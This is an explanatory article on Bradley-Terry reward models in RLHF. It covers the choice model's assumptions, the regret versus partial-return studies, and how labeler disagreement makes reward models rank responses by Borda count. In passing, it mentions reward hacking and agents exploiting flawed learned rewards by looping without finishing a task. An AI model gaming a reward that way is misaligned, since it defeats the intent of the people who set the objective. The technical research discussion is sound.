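# Bradley-Terry reward models in RLHF and the critiques of their assumed model of human choice

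## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model assume about the people who label the data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments about which behavior is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward to score each trial. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score, but there is no existing score for "a helpful answer" or "a clean backflip", so RLHF builds one from human comparisons.

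Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then have labelers pick the better of two outputs and use these picks to fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that get high numbers.

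Labelers pick the better of two responses, but the reward model has to give each response a number. A choice model connects the two by assuming a rule that turns hidden rewards into the probability of each human answer. Many papers call this a "preference model". The usual one, in the early papers and now, is the Bradley-Terry model. It is an assumption about how people choose, and everything the reward model learns about labelers depends on it.

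### The formula and where it comes from

Write r(A) and r(B) for the hidden rewards of two options. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a labeler prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 5 gives just over 99 percent. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of preferring A equals A's reward minus B's, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

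*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the rule to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In their version, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The rewards in the formula above are the logarithms of these strengths.

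Hamilton and his coauthors list many ways to derive the model, a few of which involve assumptions about people. One starts from a rule I. J. Good proposed in 1955, that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Under this rule, someone who picks A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each must pick A over C 88 percent of the time. This is a strong prediction, and real people's choices could violate it.

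The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from a psychological theory, R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959. The axiom implies that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that people therefore choose each option with probability proportional to some positive measure of its desirability. If that measure is the exponential of reward, the result is the Luce-Shepard rule, which is the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

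AI researchers often call the same rule "Boltzmann rationality". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define a Boltzmann-rational person as one who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

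A reward gap of 1 with β = 2 produces the same answer probabilities as a gap of 2 with β = 1. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a labeler saw little difference between two outputs or saw a large one and answered carelessly.

There are two arguments for assuming that people choose this way. Jeon et al. justify the rule as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for someone whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best available. The Bradley-Terry model also follows if people perceive each option's value with random error, the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, and people pick whichever option seems higher in value. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Hamilton et al. report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is probably the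 least worrying of the model's assumptions.

Luce's axiom is more open to challenge. Suppose a person is equally happy to walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and someone adds two more right-hand paths much like the first. The Boltzmann rule now cuts the left path's share of choices from half to a quarter. Bobu and colleagues tested this with online participants on a small grid. In the group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. The rule then predicted that 23 percent of the group shown the extra right-hand paths would go left, but 41 percent did. The second group had only 37 people, but the gap is wide.

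Text has the same difficulty, because almost every sentence has near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of someone choosing among the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should make them choose "cat" less often without affecting how often they choose "dog", whereas Luce's axiom implies that both shares fall by the same proportion. Data sets that contain only pairwise comparisons hide this problem, but it can appear when labelers see many responses at once.

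### From answers to a training loss

Once developers have fixed the choice model, fitting the reward model is ordinary statistics. For each labeled pair, the formula assigns some probability to the answer the labeler actually gave. The best reward model makes the whole collection of answers as probable as possible. Multiplying many probabilities is awkward, so developers take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that smaller is better. The loss for one pair is then

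loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is 0.31 for a pair when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when the order is reversed. Training reduces the loss by moving the two scores toward the labeler's choice.

Suppose 100 labelers compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 73 percent, which means A's score is higher than B's by log(73/27), or about 1. The split among labelers sets the size of this gap. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps shrinking as the scores move apart, so only limits on training or on the network keep the gap finite.

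The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A labeler who finds both responses dreadful can supply the same data as one who finds both excellent. In language-model training, the two responses usually answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can vary from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

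### Clips of robots and games, 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the rule into deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn both the behavior and the reward. The OpenAI and DeepMind team had found that people compare behavior more consistently than they score it. Their software showed a labeler two segments at a time, each a one- to two-second clip of the agent's behavior.

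"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used a reward model that scored every time step in a clip, and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's total reward, called its partial return. If one clip's rewards add up to 3 and the other's to 2, the formula predicts that 73 percent of answers will favor the first. The total gives early and late moments equal weight, which the paper notes could mean that the labeler does not care when in the clip things happen.

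Labelers could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the clips' summed rewards closer together. The team discarded the "can't tell" answers, so the reward model's training data did not show which comparisons people were unable to judge.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also amends the Bradley-Terry formula, which implies that labelers almost never err when the gap in reward is large. The paper assumes a 10 percent chance that the labeler answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value plus 0.05. For a gap of 5, that gives 94 percent instead of 99, and it never exceeds 95 percent, however large the gap. The change also reduces how much one careless click distorts the rewards. When a labeler picks the wrong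 clip across a gap of 5, the loss is about 2.9 instead of 5.0.

They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the known true reward from the agent. Contractors answered most queries in three to five seconds. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels there ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agents improved substantially on most games, usually doing about as well as with synthetic labels or slightly worse, but they failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

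The results were impressive as a test of the method, but they provide much less evidence about the choice model. Each result with human labels came from a single run, while the synthetic results were averaged over three or five, and one of the authors did the labeling on two of the robotics tasks. The synthetic labeler always picked the clip with the higher true reward and called equal clips a tie. Because it never made an error, its labels could not test a theory about how often people make them. The experiments also measured the agents' scores, which can be good even if predicted probabilities such as 73 percent are wrong, as long as the rewards are in a useful order.

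The team asked contractors to judge roughly as the formula assumes people do. Contractors were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For Atari, the instructions added that they should not worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

Labelers did not always follow their instructions. In the driving game Enduro, the instruction was to pass as many cars as possible, but labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing cars, which the paper describes as "shaping" the reward. This helped because an agent exploring at random seldom passes a car. With the human labels, the agent did better than the standard algorithm did with the game's own score. The labelers' choices also suggest that they were judging something other than the reward earned within the clip.

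### From clips to language, 2019 to 2022

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text. Labelers chose the best of four continuations or summaries, and the loss used the Luce-Shepard rule for four options. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, and with the hired labelers only 38 and 46 percent of the time. They noted that many of the outputs were similar and had no clear right answer. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts choices close to a coin flip in such cases.

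The version that became the template is InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, which the team used for ordinary supervised training. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team split every ranking into all its possible pairs, six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and averaged the same loss over them:

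loss = average of −log σ(r(prompt, preferred) − r(prompt, other))

Here σ(z) means 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the expression is the Bradley-Terry loss again, without the 10 percent allowance for random answers.

Splitting rankings into pairs saves labelers' time, but it fits poorly with the assumption that each answer is a separate noisy choice. A ranking can never place A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas three independent answers about equally good responses would form such a cycle a quarter of the time. The team found that pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated, and that shuffling them all into one data set made the reward model overfit. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting but didn't change the choice model. The team also handled ties differently than in 2017. The labeling interface encouraged them, but the team dropped them before training.

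The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest GPT-3, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable. The loss does not determine a zero point, so the team shifted the scores to make the contractors' written answers average zero. Reinforcement learning then used one-step episodes, in which the language model received a prompt and wrote a response, and the reward model scored the whole response once. There was no sum over time steps, so the question of how people add up reward within a clip did not arise in its 2017 form.

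Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but how often labelers agreed with each other bears more directly on the choice model. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. The InstructGPT team called these rates quite high. It also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and the choices of labelers in the remaining group with 69.6 percent accuracy.

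Two labelers with identical tastes who both follow the Bradley-Terry formula would agree 73 percent of the time if every pair of responses had a reward gap of about 1.6. Labelers who answered without noise but wanted different things could agree equally often. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats every disagreement as noise around a shared reward.

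### The assumptions

A developer who fits a reward model in this way takes the following for granted about the labelers:

1. Each option has one number, and nothing else about the option affects the labeler's choice.
2. Every labeler answers from the same reward function, whoever they are and whatever they want from the system.
3. The chance of a "wrong" answer depends only on the reward gap, so a labeler is as reliable on two long legal arguments as on two short jokes if the gap is equal.
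4. The odds between two options stay the same whatever other options the labeler has seen or could have chosen.
5. When the options are clips of behavior, the labeler judges each by the reward summed over the clip, and not, for instance, by regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fell short of the best possible ones.

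## Do people judge behavior by the reward it earns or by how good the decisions were?

When Christiano's team fitted rewards to clips of robots and games in 2017, they assumed that labelers favor the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones.

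Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to hit the wall but escapes with only a scrape. The first car has earned more reward, because it has not yet been penalized, while the second has received a small penalty for the scrape. They suspect that most people would still prefer the second clip.

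### Partial return and regret

The value of a state, written V*(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. If chance plays no part in the task, a clip's regret depends on its partial return and on the values of the states where it starts and ends:

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

V*(start) is the best total reward available when the clip begins. The part in brackets is the best total the agent can still reach after what it did in the clip. Regret is the difference between the two, which is the reward lost through the agent's decisions. It is zero if every decision was optimal and positive otherwise.

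Suppose an agent in a grid loses 1 point with every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show two steps and start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5 for both. In the good clip, the agent walks toward the goal, earns −2 and ends in a state worth −3, so the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the bad clip, the agent walks away from the goal. It also earns −2 but ends in a state worth −7, so the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

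Because both clips earn −2, the partial return model predicts that half of all labelers will pick each one. The regret model compares regrets instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

With a gap of 4, the model predicts that 98 percent of people will pick the good clip. The logistic curve and the training loss stay the same. Knox and colleagues therefore accept the Bradley-Terry rule and object only to what developers put into it.

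Chance complicates the definition, because a good decision can turn out badly. For such tasks, the researchers compare the value of each state with Q*(s, a), the total reward that follows on average if the agent takes action a there and acts optimally afterward:

regret = sum over steps of (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Buying a lottery ticket that is a bad bet has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. Someone judging by partial return would prefer the winning purchase to not buying.

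### What unlimited labels could reveal

A choice model is identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal behavior as the true one. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model sometimes isn't. They assumed that labelers compare every possible pair of clips infinitely many times.

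The proof for regret relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which only clips made up entirely of optimal decisions reach. These clips therefore come top in the ranking implied by the labels, and any reward function that reproduces all the labels must put the same clips at the top. Those clips identify the optimal actions in each state, which determines the optimal behavior. The argument requires only that the clip with lower regret is preferred more than half the time and that clips with equal regret are each preferred half the time, so it works with or without noise in the labels.

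Learning from preferences based on partial return can fail even when labelers make no errors. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a bet with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is 11, the bet is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the bet is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should decline. A labeler who judges by partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the labels can't show whether to bet. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the bet when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether the bet wins or loses.

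Noisy labels can in theory solve the partial return model's problem, because the error rate depends on the gap in reward between the two options. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would pick the safe option over the winning bet about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Realistic data sets are far too small to measure this difference. Simulations also tested both models on grids with risky cells, using 3,000 pairs of clips for each grid. When the reward was 1,000 for winning and −50 for losing, the partial return model led to near-optimal behavior in none of 10 grids, even with noisy labels, while the regret model did so in all 10.

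Tasks that can end at different times cause a different problem, which noise doesn't solve. In the grid where each step costs 1 point, the agent should reach the goal quickly. If every reward rises by 2, each step earns 1 point and the agent should wander forever. But the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the partial return model predicts the same labels as before, and those labels are compatible with both "reach the goal" and "never reach the goal". The regret model predicts different labels, because walking toward the goal is now a mistake. Developers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano's team did.

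Partial return also loses information when clips are only one step long. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With a low discount factor, an agent may take a small reward now over a larger one later. Nothing in a one-step clip is delayed, so partial return labels are the same whatever the discount factor is, and developers can't infer the discount factor from them. Regret labels do contain information about it, because the regret of a single step depends on everything that could follow.

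### An experiment with a delivery van

These proofs concern what labels would reveal if people followed one model or the other. To find out how people do choose, Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The team dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

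The researchers measured how well each choice model predicted these preferences, using the same cross-entropy loss that developers use to train reward models. Guessing 50 percent every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 54 percent to the answer a participant gave. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, or about 57 percent.

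A gain of three percentage points is small, but people's answers are noisy and no model could predict them all. The researchers also fitted a more flexible model, which could give any weight to the partial return, the value of the starting state and the value of the final state. Its loss was 0.55, equivalent to assigning a probability of about 58 percent to each answer people gave. The partial return model achieved half of the flexible model's improvement over guessing, and the regret model achieved about five-sixths. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano's team had done, didn't improve any of the models.

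The flexible model's weights are more informative than the losses. Under the regret model, the partial return, the value of the final state and the value of the starting state should all have weights of equal size. The final state's value counted 94 percent as much as the partial return, so participants cared strongly about where a clip left the van, but the starting state's value counted only 53 percent as much as the partial return. People seem to make some allowance for a van that starts in a bad position, but less than the regret model predicts.

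The choice of clips probably made the gap between the two models look larger than it would in everyday use. The study included many pairs chosen because the models disagree on them. This is a sensible way to tell the models apart, but randomly chosen pairs might contain fewer disagreements.

### Does the better model lead to better behavior?

The purpose of predicting labels is to learn a useful reward function. The team therefore split the human data into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each, and scored the resulting behavior on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal behavior (a score above 0.9) more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always reached it, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher.

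The partial return model needed extra data to do this well. After it did badly on the first batch, the researchers collected more pairs, including some in which one clip ended early. Such clips show whether an extra move is good or bad, which determines the constant that clips of equal length leave undetermined. Without the early-ending clips, the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999.

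The team also generated 100 random delivery tasks in which each choice model learned from labels it had produced. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behavior in 83 tasks and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, they did so in 96 and 91. When each model learned from the other's labels, the partial return model did better than the regret model. The regret model may therefore be the more fragile of the two if people don't choose the way it assumes.

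The experiment is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but it can't show that they judge decisions rather than outcomes. The delivery world contained no chance, so someone who judges the quality of decisions gives the same answers as someone who judges what the van gained and where it ended up. Another reason for caution is that the researchers knew exactly what each participant was supposed to want, because they had taught participants the reward function, whereas nobody knows this in most uses of RLHF.

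The regret model also assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior, but Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a labeler may not know what it is, especially in an unfamiliar task. In their choice model, a labeler adds the reward in a clip to a rough estimate of how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving the same way. This model requires less of the labeler and still favors an agent walking toward its goal over one walking away. However, it ignores the value of the starting state, which had some influence on the van drivers' choices. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model, based on the best possible continuation instead of the likely one, and found that learning with regret did as well or better.

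### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people judge by regret, the success of RLHF systems that assume they judge by partial return needs explaining. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what function developers fit to the preferences when they wrongly make that assumption.

Both choice models add up one number per step and compare the totals. When labelers judge by regret, the number that fits their answers is each action's "optimal advantage", which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in every state gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can get a total of at most 0, which it reaches by always taking the best action, so it learns the right behavior even though it wrongly assumes that labelers judged by reward.

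An agent may also learn faster from these numbers, because each one already reflects how good an action is in the long run. In the team's simulations, agents needed less experience to learn from them than from the true reward. Christiano's team seems to have benefited in the same way when its labelers rewarded progress toward passing cars in Enduro.

The trouble comes from errors in the learned numbers. The best action's number is usually close to 0 but not exactly 0, and comparing clips of equal length can't show whether all the numbers are too high or too low. If the numbers around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can gain without limit by circling forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going.

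Knox and colleagues compared agents that treat the numbers as rewards with agents that take the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 from then on, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The researchers warn against concluding that the partial return assumption is safe.

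### Single responses and longer conversations

For a chatbot that answers one prompt and then stops, the two choice models are the same. The regret of response A is V*(prompt) − Q*(prompt, A), and the regret of response B is V*(prompt) − Q*(prompt, B). Subtracting one from the other cancels V*(prompt). Nothing happens after the response, so Q* is the response's own reward, and only the difference between the two rewards is left, as in the InstructGPT loss. Evidence that people judge by regret is therefore not an objection to using a reward model for single responses.

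In a longer conversation, Q* also includes the value of what a response makes possible later. If a user asks for help with a vague problem, a clarifying question may earn little reward itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. A labeler who judges by partial return would rate the question low, while one who judges by regret would give it credit for the better answer to come.

Developers of early chatbots compared single turns and trained the model as if each turn were the whole task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. According to Knox and colleagues, this is hard to justify if the learned number is a reward, because training should then count the rewards from later turns too. If labelers judge by regret, the number already accounts for later turns, and choosing the response with the highest number is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations,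 but the difference starts to matter when developers want to add up rewards over a whole conversation, because they can't learn from one-turn comparisons based on partial return how much to discount later turns.

### Learning without a reward model

If labelers judge by regret, developers may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action equals α × log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the optimal agent takes action a in state s, and α sets how much variety is worth. Leaving out discounting, the regret model becomes

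P(A over B) = σ(α × (sum of log π over clip A − sum of log π over clip B))

Here σ is again the logistic function. The only unknown is the agent's behavior, so developers can fit it directly to the labels with ordinary supervised training. The problem of the missing constant also disappears, because an agent's action probabilities must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal behavior given unlimited labels that follow the regret model. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat them on five of six tasks.

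Other researchers have since adopted the regret model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret to train language models directly from preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the 2022 experiment as a reason to simulate labels on whole episodes rather than on clips scored by summed reward. Partial return and regret rank two whole episodes identically when the episodes start from the same state and involve no chance.

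### Changing the labelers instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the choice model. They tested three interventions, again using the delivery game. The first showed labelers each clip's partial return or regret. The second taught them to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to target partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to target regret. The team also repeated the teaching experiment with a new game, which had a space setting and different rewards, to see whether the training would transfer.

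The table gives the share of answers that matched the clip each model ranks higher. Control groups received no intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then labeling a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
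| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the quantity worked for both models, but developers can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching the rule worked for both models in the original game, but only partial return training transferred to the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Participants with regret training found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. Every experiment except the one that showed the quantity had only 9 or 10 people per group.

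In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than partial return did, which supports the 2022 finding with new participants. People also seemed to find regret more natural. When participants in the original teaching experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, regret averaged 6.3 and partial return 4.2.

Getting labelers to follow a model doesn't remove the model's other weaknesses. People trained on partial return followed it closely in the original game, yet the reward functions learned from their answers often led to poor behavior. This was probably because the data had too few of the early-ending clips that partial return needs. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

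A further experiment tested whether people judge decisions or outcomes, which the 2022 study had left open. It added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result. In the control group of 10 people, a model based on what the van gained and where it ended up matched 67.8 percent of answers, and regret matched 65.9 percent. When people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, regret matched 61.2 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. People clearly care about more than the reward earned in a clip, but these results don't settle whether they give an agent credit for a good decision that turns out badly.

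## What does the reward model learn when labelers differ?

The choice models so far assume that all labelers have the same reward function in mind, whether they judge by reward or by regret. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when labelers' reward functions differ. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives low scores to answers about the grants, and the chatbot mentions the grants less. Most students get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

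The customers' incomes affected their choices, but the reward model's input was only the text. Siththaranjan's team calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeler's answer but is not an input to the reward model. It can arise because people want different things, as these customers do, or because developers merge data with different objectives, for example when some labelers pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Labelers may also have information missing from the model's input, such as the date. People also make errors, which the team treats as the effect of unseen influences on a person's judgment.

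### Noise and disagreement can look the same

The 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's labelers could come from noise or from differences in taste. If all labelers share the same taste but judge noisily, each picking response A over response B with 84 percent probability, two of them will agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73 percent of the time. If instead 84 percent of labelers always pick A and 16 percent always pick B, two labelers chosen at random will agree just as often. The Bradley-Terry model fits both groups with the same reward gap.

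Developers could tell the two groups apart by asking each labeler the same question twice. Noisy labelers would repeat their answer 73 percent of the time, and labelers with fixed opinions would always repeat theirs. But most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one label.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets in which several people had labeled each pair of responses. Not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of one data set and 24 percent of the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out why. The most common cause was response length, which played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in one data set and 44 percent in the other. Errors in the responses, which some labelers may have missed, played a part in 14 and 24 percent.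 The figures for causes are rough because the researchers were guessing at the labelers' reasons and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, most of the disagreements don't appear to come from careless labeling.

### The reward model as a vote count

A reward model has to give each response a single score even when labelers disagree about it. Siththaranjan and his coauthors proved that, under certain conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

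Suppose 60 percent of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of labelers think A is the best response.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that responses that win more often must have higher rewards. This follows because the loss is lowest when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average, and a response's predicted win rate rises with its reward. In the example, the best fit puts B about 0.3 above A, and A about 1.2 above C. These rewards get all three averages right, but they predict that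 B beats A 58 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The choice of pairs can reverse which response gets the higher reward. If developers remove C from the example, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding a paraphrase of C instead widens B's lead, raising its score from 0.7 to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.6. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and his coauthors describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but developers must still decide which responses count as similar.

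In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, half of the labelers value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average value. Even with unlimited data, the method ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, but below the first when the third makes up 4 percent.

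Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because one network scores them all. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry training can rank one response above another even when every labeler prefers the second, which Borda count itself never does.

Borda count has merits. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent of labelers rank A last. According to Halpern's team, the rule favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and the classic complaint is that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly win, although they have the lowest average value. Some developers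 might be happy with that result, but few who use the Bradley-Terry loss intend to choose a voting rule.

Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. If A's supporters in the example claim to prefer C to B, they lower B's score without lowering A's. A wins if slightly more than a third of them do this. Paid contractors have little reason to bother, and they would need some idea of which responses were competing. The risk seems greater when the feedback comes from users who care how the system behaves.

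### Strength of preference

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which evaluators always judge option A to be worth 1. They judge option B to be worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, but in the other 60 percent they overlook its value and judge it to be worth 0. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and so gets the higher reward, although the average value evaluators give B is 4, compared with 1 for A.

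The comparisons are misleading in this case because the evaluators are missing something. If 40 percent of people really valued B at 10 and the rest at 0, it would be less clear which option the system should favor. Averaging would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

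The researchers proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model still ranks options by their average value when labelers disagree, as long as people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Most ordinary kinds of random error, including normally distributed errors, meet the theorem's other requirements. Disagreement can distort the ranking when some options divide people more than others. For example, advice about Pell Grants is worth a great deal to some students and nothing to others, while advice about essays is probably of some use to nearly everyone.

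Without such an assumption, no method can reliably rank options by average value from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half of the people value B at 3 and half at −1, averaging 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, averaging −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so they produce identical data, but B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second.

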